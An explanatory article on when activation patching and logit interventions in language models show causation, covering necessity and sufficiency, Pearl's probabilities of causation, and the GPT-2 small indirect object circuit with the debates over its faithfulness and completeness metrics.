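# When does changing a model's activations or logits show what causes its behaviour?

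## What it means for an activation to be sufficient for a behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study how a neural network's computations produce its outputs, and one of their main tools is intervention. They overwrite some of a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes partway through a run, then let the rest of the run proceed as usual and compare the output with that of an untouched run. If the output changes, those activations can affect it, at least under the conditions of the experiment. Researchers usually also want to know whether the activations are enough to bring about the behaviour, and whether the model ordinarily produces the behaviour through them. An experiment can show an effect without answering either question. Researchers also use the word "sufficient" for several claims of very different strength.

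Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic increasingly investigates cases of misaligned behaviour, and that these investigations often depend on "what a model was 'thinking' when it acted" or on what in the context drove its decisions. If an investigator mistakes an activation that can force the behaviour for the one that caused it, the developer may train or monitor against the wrong thing.

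### From a prompt to the logits

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar layers. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent model continues with "Rome". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (A real model may split "Colosseum" into several tokens, but here it counts as one, so the prompt has four.) A lookup table then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments of this kind, each vector has 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers.

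These vectors are the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: a head working at the last token, "in", can read the vector at "Colosseum" and add something derived from it to the vector at "in". Multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time, and their units, the neurons, respond to combinations of features already present there. For one layer, at one position:

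$$x_{\text{after}} = x_{\text{before}} + \text{outputs of the attention heads} + \text{output of the MLP}$$

An activation is any intermediate vector that the network computes, such as the output of an attention head or an MLP, or the residual stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

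$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of "Rome" exceeds the logit of "Paris" by 3, the model gives "Rome" about twenty times the probability of "Paris". Researchers therefore often measure a behaviour as the logit difference between a right answer and a wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that detects that a place name should come next, doesn't change this difference.

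### Patching in two directions

In the notation of causal inference, $do(h := \tilde h)$ means that the researcher sets the activation $h$ to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The simplest choice is zero. But activations encode many facts about the prompt at once, such as that the text is in English, that the sentence is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Setting an activation to zero removes all the facts it encoded, so a changed output does not show which of them mattered.

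Patching is more selective. The researcher replaces an activation with the activation from the same place in another run, on a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", so that the landmark varies and everything else stays the same. If "The Colosseum is in" is the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" the corrupted one, the researcher can patch in either direction:

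- A restoring patch, or denoising, puts an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. The researcher looks for patches that bring "Rome" back.
- A corrupting patch, or noising, puts an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. The researcher looks for patches that make the model lose "Rome".

The effect is rarely all or nothing, so researchers put it on a scale. With $LD$ for the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris",

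$$\text{recovered fraction} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovered fraction of 0 means that the patched run behaves like the corrupted run, and 1 means that it behaves like the clean run. Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a restoring patch raises it to 2. The recovered fraction is then 6/8, or 0.75. But a patch can give a recovered fraction of 0.5 without restoring anything, if it removes the information about the landmark so that the model favours neither city and the logit difference is 0. Checking a third city helps distinguish this case from real restoration, which raises the logit for "Rome" above the logit for "London" as well as the one for "Paris".

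The choice of prompts also limits which components patching can identify. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts identifies components that handle the difference between the two people. It does not identify a component that detects that the answer should be a country, even if the model depends on it completely, because that component does the same thing in both runs.

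### Three claims that share a word

The weakest claim is that an activation is sufficient in context, meaning that it produces the behaviour when the rest of the run stays at a stated background. A restoring patch tests this, with the corrupted run as the background. Heimersheim and Nanda show how weak this claim can be with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the lowest layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

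Restoring the neuron's output alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output alone does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. The neuron played no part in combining the two words, though. Its clean value comes from a run in which everything upstream was clean, so it already reflects the results of all the earlier computation. A late activation can therefore be sufficient in context because it already contains the answer.

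A set of components is sufficient in isolation when it produces the behaviour while the researcher replaces everything outside the set. To confirm a proposed circuit, meaning a collection of components that is responsible for a behaviour, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting all the components outside it, on prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle, and checking that the behaviour survives. This test requires the whole circuit, whereas restoring activations in a corrupted run can succeed with only a set of connections that cuts across it. In the Nobel example, the isolation test requires the researcher to keep three connections clean: from "Nobel" to the head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. Starting from the corrupted run, the researcher needs to restore only the first and third, because the head then passes on its restored value.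 A set that passes the isolation test may still include components that contribute nothing, and a different set might pass too.

The third claim is that the model uses an activation as a state, meaning that later computation treats the written value as the variable it is said to encode, and the result changes correctly with the text that follows. Suppose a researcher patches the "Louvre" activation into the Colosseum prompt and the model answers "Paris". The model may now be treating the landmark as the Louvre, or the patch may only be adding to the logit of "Paris". Changing the rest of the sentence separates the two explanations. If the model is treating the landmark as the Louvre, it should answer "Paris" after "is in the city of" and "France" after "is in the country of". If it answers "Paris" both times, the patch has raised the logit of "Paris" without changing the landmark.

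Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for steering vectors, which are fixed directions that researchers add to activations to push a model towards a behaviour such as refusal or politeness. If the behaviour varies with the strength of the vector, the vector is a control handle. The claim that the model has a "refusal variable" means that the model's own computation uses that variable. To support this claim, they also want evidence that the vector works across different kinds of text, that it acts on a limited part of the activation, and ideally that interventions on it combine properly with the model's other computations.

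### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Causal inference has had exact definitions for the two directions of patching since well before anyone patched a transformer. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, consider a possible cause $X$ and an effect $Y$, each either true or false. Write $x$ and $y$ for "true", $x'$ and $y'$ for "false", and $y_x$ for "$Y$ would be true if $X$ were set to true". Then:

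$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

$$PS = P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

$$PNS = P(y_x, y'_{x'})$$

The probability of necessity, $PN$, takes cases in which cause and effect both occurred and gives the chance that the effect would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency, $PS$, takes cases in which both were absent and gives the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the effect. $PNS$ is the chance that the effect follows the cause both ways, present with it and absent without it. The three quantities are linked:

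$$PNS = P(x, y)\,PN + P(x', y')\,PS$$

Now let $X$ be "this activation has its clean value" and $Y$ be "the model shows the behaviour". A corrupting patch starts from a run in which both are true and removes $X$, which is the situation in the definition of $PN$. A restoring patch starts from a run in which both are false and adds $X$, which is the situation in the definition of $PS$. The two patches condition on different cases, and there is no reason to expect the same answer from both. (In causal discovery, the field that infers causal graphs from data, "causal sufficiency" means something unrelated: that the measured variables have no unmeasured common causes.)

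Tian and Pearl show that frequencies alone cannot fix any of these quantities, even when nothing confounds cause and effect. Suppose a treatment is random, and half of the treated people recover and half of the untreated people recover. Maybe the treatment does nothing for anyone, in which case $PNS$ is 0. Or maybe it cures half of the people and prevents the recovery of the other half, in which case $PNS$ is 0.5. The data are the same. Without confounding, the general bounds are

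$$\max[0,\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')] \;\le\; PNS \;\le\; \min[P(y \mid x),\; P(y' \mid x')]$$

which here gives the range from 0 to 0.5. The range shrinks to a single number, the difference $P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')$, if one may assume that the cause never prevents the effect.

A researcher can run a network on the same prompt with and without the clean activation and see both outcomes, whereas a doctor can't see how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment. Averaging over prompts hides some of this information. A mean recovered fraction of 0.5 over a hundred prompts could mean that the patch restores half of the logit difference on every prompt, or all of it on fifty prompts and none on the others.

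The same definitions apply to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps of this reasoning. They replaced a step, had a model rewrite the rest, and dropped the step if the answer was still correct. On school mathematics problems, one version of the method cut the chains from about eight steps to two, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. The original chains were usually sufficient for the right answer, but most of their steps were unnecessary.

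### Two components, three ways to combine them

The smallest case in which the patches disagree has two components, $A$ and $B$, that feed an output $Y$. Both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda work through the case in which $Y$ needs both components ($A$ AND $B$) and the case in which either is enough ($A$ OR $B$). A sum, $Y = A + B$, is a useful third case. The table shows the results of patching $A$ alone; by symmetry, patching $B$ alone gives the same numbers.

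| Rule for Y | Clean Y | Corrupted Y | Y after restoring A | Fraction recovered | Y after corrupting A | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A researcher who used only restoring patches would wrongly conclude that $A$ plays no part in the AND circuit, because restoring $A$ leaves $B$ corrupted and the output stays at 0. A researcher who used only corrupting patches would make the same mistake about $A$ in the OR circuit, because $B$ remains clean and is enough to produce the output. The two kinds of patch agree only for the sum, where each component accounts for half the effect. Patching $A$ and $B$ together gives a full effect in both directions in all three circuits, so a large group of components can pass both tests while its members fail one or the other. OR arrangements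 also matter in practice, because real circuits contain redundant parts, as the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects does.

To compute Pearl's probabilities for these gates, suppose that $A$ and $B$ are each on half of the time, independently of each other. In the AND circuit, $A$ has a $PN$ of 1 and a $PS$ of 1/2. The $PS$ is 1/2 because, when $A$ is off, switching it on turns the output on only if $B$ is also on. In the OR circuit, $A$ has a $PN$ of 1/2 and a $PS$ of 1. $PNS$ is 1/2 in both circuits.

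But the restoring patch in the table gave 0 for the AND circuit, not 1/2, because the corrupted prompt had switched off both $A$ and $B$. The patch restored $A$ only while $B$ was off. In the same network, a corrupted prompt that switched off only $A$ would have given a recovered fraction of 1. In the Nobel example, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest corrupting just one of the two words at a time for a related reason, to find out which component depends on which input.

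The choice of measure can also make a sum look like a logic gate. Suppose the true rule is the sum, but the researcher records only whether the model answers correctly. If a correct answer requires $Y$ to be above 1.5, the sum looks like an AND gate, because neither component reaches the threshold alone. If $Y$ only has to be above 0.5, the sum looks like an OR gate. A graded measure such as the logit difference avoids this error.

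### When a perfect score carries no information

Some interventions recover the behaviour completely in any transformer whatever. Suppose a researcher takes the corrupted run on "The Louvre is in" and, after layer 5, replaces the residual stream at all four token positions with the residual stream from the clean run. Let $F$ be the function that the remaining layers and the unembedding compute. In the clean run,

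$$\text{logits} = F(x_1^{\text{clean}}, x_2^{\text{clean}}, x_3^{\text{clean}}, x_4^{\text{clean}})$$

and in the patched run the logits are exactly the same, because $F$ has exactly the same inputs. The recovered fraction is 1. It would be 1 after any other layer, and it would be 1 in a network with random weights, provided that the two prompts give different logit differences to begin with. Before the first layer, the patch amounts to typing in the clean prompt. The result follows from the layout of the network and holds whatever the network has learned.

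Setting the logits controls the output even more directly. Raising the logit of "Rome" far enough makes a model answer "Rome" to any question, including where the Louvre is, but this is not evidence that the model believes the Louvre is in Italy. A milder form of the same problem is easier to miss when restoring activations. After the last layer, only the vector at the final position is used to compute the logits for the next token, so restoring that vector restores the answer in full. A sweep over layers and positions will therefore always show a large effect there.

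By definition, all of these interventions are sufficient in context. A sufficiency result becomes more informative as the experiment moves away from this limit, which it can do in three respects. The first is size. Recovering 80% of the logit difference with 1% of a model's components narrows down the possible mechanisms far more than recovering 90% with 10% of them.

Sufficiency also depends on whether the written values are ones the network produces on ordinary text. Zero has no special meaning for most activations. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patches from other prompts partly because these tend to keep the network closer to its usual range. Outside that range, an intervention can make the network produce the right answer through pathways it doesn't use on ordinary text.

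The last is variety of context. Patching results hold for the prompts tested and may not hold for others. If a patch that turns "Rome" into "Paris" in one sentence frame also works with other landmarks, wordings and continuations, it becomes hard to argue that the patch merely makes one word more likely.

### The three rungs, and claims that outrun them

Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs. Joshi and colleagues illustrate each rung with refusal, in which a model declines a harmful request.

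An activation $h$ is associated with refusal if knowing $h$ helps to predict the output $y$, so that $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. We can then say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer might still have no influence on the output, since something earlier could affect both.

On the intervention rung of the causal ladder, the researcher sets the activation $h$ to $\tilde h$ and compares the resulting probability of refusal, $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, with the ordinary refusal rate. A difference supports the claim that intervening on this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions. On this view, it does not show that the activation is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect carries over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

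A counterfactual question is about one case that has already happened. For example, if a jailbreak worked on a particular prompt, we can ask what change to the activation would have made the model refuse. The answer applies only to that run, and we can't extend it to other prompts without an account of how the model's parts depend on each other.

Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder does not justify claims on the next. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often make such claims anyway, and they want each study to name the quantity it estimates, the interventions it allows, and the rival explanations that its evidence cannot tell apart. In their patching example, researchers find that altering a set of components $S$ shifts the output, and then call $S$ "the mechanism". The experiment has not shown that the behaviour needs $S$, or that $S$ is the only set that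 would do. Joshi and colleagues call $S$ "sufficient" only in the sense that changing it is enough to change the output, which is weaker than any of the three claims above. They treat necessity as a question for the counterfactual rung and regard patching in both directions as one practical step towards an answer. For a single prompt and a stated replacement value, though, a researcher can rerun the model and observe the result. It is harder to choose the replacement, decide what to hold fixed, and justify generalising from these prompts to others.

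To see how common the mismatch is, they gave each of 186 claims from 50 papers one rung for its method and one for its wording. By their main count, 53.5% of the claims were worded at a higher rung than the method supports. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because they used "encodes" or "the circuit" to describe the result of a patching experiment.

The figure is uncertain because language models did most of the annotation, and they disagree. When seven models classified the same claims independently, the share they judged overstated ranged from 34% to 66%. When Joshi and colleagues excluded gaps that rested only on conventional phrasing, the figure was 47%. They also classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their annotation guide puts it on the top rung, but the checklist they offer other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. They say that the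 pilot measures how a reader could interpret the wording, and that it doesn't show the findings to be untrustworthy. Still, when a paper reports that a model "represents" or "computes" something, the pilot gives readers reason to check which activations the researchers changed, against what background, and what they measured.

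## Finding who receives the gift: the indirect object circuit in GPT-2

Researchers have checked one circuit in GPT-2 small on these points more often than most other circuits. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the model has to pick the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

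Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time. The difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to a probability about 35 times as high. They claim that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. Their circuit for this procedure contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

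### From the repeated name to the answer

An attention head computes a query at the position it is updating, and a key and a value at every position it can read. The better a key matches the query, the more the head attends to that position and copies its value. Earlier components can therefore influence a head through its query, keys or values.

The table lists the circuit's seven groups of heads. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

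| Group | Heads | Where they work | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went", after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Find "went" through the Previous Token heads' record and write a similar signal |
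| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Read this signal and turn the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | Replace the Name Movers when these are missing |

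Wang and colleagues checked whether Name Movers copy names in general by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also wanted to know what the S-Inhibition heads write. They patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with different names, a different order of names, or both, and found two signals. One identifies the repeated name and the other gives the position of its first occurrence. A simple sum predicts the logit difference quite well:

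$$LD \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for a reversed one. Reversing both signals changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, because the Name Movers now attended to the first "John" and copied it. This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the model uses an activation as a state, since the patch changed where later heads attended rather than simply adding to the logit of "John".

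### Patching one route at a time

If a researcher patches S-Inhibition head 8.6 in the ordinary way, every later component can react. The resulting change in the logits is the head's total effect, and it could have travelled straight to the logits or through any of the heads in later layers. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes. It takes a sender, which is a head, and a receiver, which can be another head's query, keys or values, or the final residual stream:

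1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". Store the activations from both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the sender set to its value from the three-name sentence and every other head frozen at its original value. Let the MLPs recompute, and save what the receiver would have computed.
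3. Run the original sentence once more, set only the receiver to the saved value, and let everything after it recompute.

With the other heads frozen, the sender can affect the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits, where "direct" includes paths through MLPs.

"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the circuit backwards from the logits. Patching the direct paths to the logits from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the Name Movers, greatly reduced the logit difference. Patching those from 10.7 and 11.10, the Negative Name Movers, greatly increased it. Patching paths into the Name Movers' queries then identified the four S-Inhibition heads, and patching paths into the S-Inhibition heads' values identified the Duplicate Token and Induction heads.

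### Three tests of a circuit

Path patching tests one link at a time. To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over three-name sentences from the same template. This average preserves what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, but not the name's identity. They left the MLPs in place, and the circuit depends on them, because the model's logit difference is −1.1 when every MLP except the first is removed.

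Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference for a circuit $C$ under this treatment, and $F(M)$ the logit difference for the whole model. Faithfulness is the gap between them:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The 26-head circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference, falling short by 0.46. In the previous section's terms, the circuit is close to sufficient in isolation.

Completeness asks whether the circuit and the model still agree after the same damage to both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, this gap should be small:

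$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Suppose that a model has two identical pathways and that either can produce the answer. A circuit containing just one of them is perfectly faithful. But if $K$ is that pathway, removing it leaves the circuit with nothing while the model still has the other, so the gap is large. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small gaps. A search that built $K$ one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and it is hard to say what is missing because the sets found by the search mix heads from several groups.

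Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter in some situation. There must be a set $K$ of other heads for which this difference is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

With the other two Duplicate Token heads removed, removing head 0.1 lowers the logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60. At the other extreme, with all the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers removed, removing the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.41. Every head changes the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, but that is a low threshold.

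A circuit with half as many heads scores about as well on faithfulness, so a high faithfulness score does not show that a set of heads is *the* mechanism. The smaller circuit contains the Name Movers, the S-Inhibition heads, the Previous Token heads, two Induction heads and two Duplicate Token heads. It did worse on completeness when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them, but the deliberate search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

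### When the main heads are missing

Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers from the full model, and the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest positive direct effects on the logits. When they repeated path patching on the model without these heads, they found other heads writing "Mary" to the logits. Both Negative Name Movers also opposed the right answer less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now supported it.

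"Interpretability in the Wild" labels eight heads Backup Name Movers, using a cut-off it describes as arbitrary. Four of these behave much like Name Movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two behave in other ways. The paper suggests, but does not test, that the compensation may come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favours models that can cope without them.

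GPT-2 small therefore does not need its Name Movers for this task, although they do contribute on ordinary sentences. Path patching holds the other heads at their usual values, so it measures the Name Movers' direct effect, which is large. Removing the Name Movers lets the other heads react, so it measures the total effect, which is small. Other heads can also write the name, so the Name Movers are not the only pathway to the answer.

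Philosophers distinguish two situations of this kind. In overdetermination, two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and a second would take over if the first were absent, like a generator that starts only when the mains fails. Aaron Mueller argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that in both situations, interpretability methods that look for components whose removal changes the output can miss causes. Mueller also warned that one component can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third, which is a problem for anyone who assembles a circuit link by link.

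Some of the eight backup heads behave more like backups than others. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) corrupted each head to measure its contribution to the logit difference, with and without the Name Movers. Removing the Name Movers raised the contribution of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31 and that of head 11.2 from −0.36 to 0.24. But the contributions of 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, three of the four backup heads that most resemble Name Movers, hardly changed. On this measure, those three are not backups for the Name Movers, although they were labelled as backups because of their direct effects.

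### Sorting connections into gates

Two pathways that can each produce the answer form an OR gate. As the two-component example in the previous section showed, corrupting a single component misses OR gates, and restoring a single component misses AND gates. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used these failures to tell the gates apart in GPT-2 small.

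Most automated circuit searches use corrupting patches. A greedy search tests connections one at a time and discards those that make no difference. At an OR gate, it discards the first input because the second still works, then keeps the second because nothing is left to replace it. Which input it keeps depends on the search order. A method that scores each connection separately, with the rest of the model intact, gives both inputs low scores and discards them.

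Chen and colleagues ran three search methods, each with corrupting patches and again with restoring patches, and compared the resulting circuits. They assigned a connection to an AND gate if it appeared only with corrupting patches and to an OR gate if it appeared only with restoring patches. If it appeared with both, they assigned it to an adder, in which each input contributes separately.

To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did little. For adders, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The small effect of removing a single OR connection is almost guaranteed, because a connection gets that label only if corrupting it alone has little effect. Comparing one removal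 with two is more informative, because the sorting procedure did not measure pairs.

They also compared ordinary circuits, found with corrupting patches alone, with circuits of the same size found with both kinds of patch. The combined circuits were about as faithful, but removing them damaged the model more, which suggests that they included more of the redundant routes. They also varied less between runs. With 1,000 connections on the indirect object task, two runs of one search method disagreed about roughly 90 more connections when it used corrupting patches alone than when it used both kinds. The difference was about 22 for another method and about 5 for the third, which scores connections separately.

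Chen and colleagues matched the gates to the head groups above and found that the inputs to OR gates came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND gates tended to join heads with different functions. This fits a circuit whose steps depend on each other and whose heads partly duplicate each other within a step. These results don't yet support a count of GPT-2's gates, because the proportions of the three types varied with the search method and the sorting assumes that the corrupting and restoring circuits have equal numbers of connections. If one circuit is much larger, some adders will be misclassified as AND or OR gates.

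### One head, two importance scores

Vaidyanathan and colleagues put a number on the disagreement between the two kinds of patch. Let $Y$ be the logit difference in a given run. For any head,

$$Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupting patch}} = (Y_{\text{restoring patch}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}) + INT$$

The left side is the loss from corrupting the head in a clean run, and the bracket is the gain from restoring it in a corrupted run. Rearranging gives the interaction effect:

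$$INT = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{restoring patch}} - Y_{\text{corrupting patch}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

This term measures how much the head's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. In the earlier example, it is 1 for a single input to the AND gate, −1 for an input to the OR gate and 0 for an input to the sum. It is 0 whenever the effects of the head and of everything that bypasses it are additive.

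In GPT-2 small, the interaction can be almost as large as the effect itself. The test used 1,000 pairs of ordinary and three-name sentences. Restoring Name Mover 9.9 raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head. Corrupting it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth and made the interaction −2.281. The heads that detect the repeated name ranked higher under corrupting patches. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads were in the top 26 under corrupting patches, but only one was under restoring patches. During a restoring patch, these heads depend on others that are still processing the three-name sentence, which has no repeated name.

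The choice of corrupted sentence therefore changes the size of the interaction. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.51 with three-name sentences and 0.92 when the corrupted sentences only swapped the two names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the correlation with three-name sentences was 0.15. A ranking of heads by importance means little unless the researcher also reports the direction of the patch and the corrupted prompt.

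Groups of heads also interact. Corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting just the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. This means the heads outside the circuit help the model while the circuit is working, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is corrupted.

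One link in the circuit looks much more additive. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, asked whether the effect of a Name Mover stays the same after a change to an S-Inhibition head. Let $u$ and $v$ be replacement outputs for the S-Inhibition head and the Name Mover, and let 0 stand for the clean output of either. They measured

$$T(u,v) = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

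which is zero if the two effects add exactly. Patching one head at a time can't supply all four terms, because a change to the S-Inhibition head also changes what the Name Mover writes. Kadu and colleagues therefore set both outputs by hand. The typical departure from additivity was 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect, although in a typical run the largest single departure reached 17.4%. A second experiment on 24 new sentences, with criteria fixed beforehand, also found small departures. They still call the result exploratory, because a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive.

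These findings are compatible with the large interactions above. In the original account, S-Inhibition heads work by changing which positions the Name Movers attend to. Once the researcher fixes the Name Mover's output, S-Inhibition heads can no longer change it, so the experiment tests only how the two heads' outputs combine on the way to the logits.

### The same circuit with different scores

Some early disagreements about this circuit came from the choice of experimental method. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used ordinary restoring patches to look for its heads again. They corrupted the second "John" by either swapping in the other name or adding random noise to its vector. With the probability of the right name as the measure, swapping found one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads, while noise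 found no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition heads. When they corrupted the first two names instead, nearly every variant found all three Name Movers.

Noise also seems to have disrupted the model's ordinary workings. On clean sentences the Name Movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. After the swap they kept the same pattern with the names exchanged, but after the noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' values brought back about half of the logit difference after the noise and all of it after the swap. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens and measuring logit differences. Probability can't fall below zero, so if the corruption has already brought the right answer's probability close to zero, a harmful head such as a Negative Name Mover can barely lower it further.

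In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit fixed and varied the faithfulness test. They replaced either whole heads or only the connections between them, took the replacement values from either an average or a single three-name sentence, and intervened either at every position or only at those the circuit specifies. The score, originally 87%, ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues consider replacing connections at specific positions closest to the original hypothesis, and the median score for that version was well above 100%.

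Even the order of averaging changes the circuit's score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives 138%. On the real data, the second calculation also gave much higher scores. The scores for individual sentences varied widely, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

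Miller and colleagues conclude that the replacement values partly define the task. Averages from three-name sentences carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to select the name. If the replacement values were zeros, the circuit would also have to supply that information, and a researcher would need to include the components that do this.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter test. It splits the network into all its separate paths from input to output, so a head can pass on its normal value along one path and a replacement along another. A circuit that names particular paths must then work through those paths alone. Miller and colleagues explain that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical, and they left it out of their own experiments. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, information can go through one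 of 12 heads or bypass them all, which gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths before counting MLPs or token positions.

Researchers have since begun to standardise these choices. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark that pairs each sentence with fixed replacement prompts and uses one definition of faithfulness:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

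Here $m$ is a logit difference, $N$ is the whole network and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. Since the benchmark compares search methods, it asks each method for circuits $C_k$ containing different proportions $k$ of the network's connections. One of its scores is the average distance from perfect faithfulness:

$$CMD = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, where 0 is best. Circuits found by patching each connection individually scored 0.02, and those found by a much faster approximation based on gradients scored 0.03. The best methods also scored 0.02 or lower on three larger models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. When the fast method used averages as replacement values, it scored 0.28 on GPT-2, partly because the benchmark tests circuits with replacement prompts, which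 favours methods that search with them.

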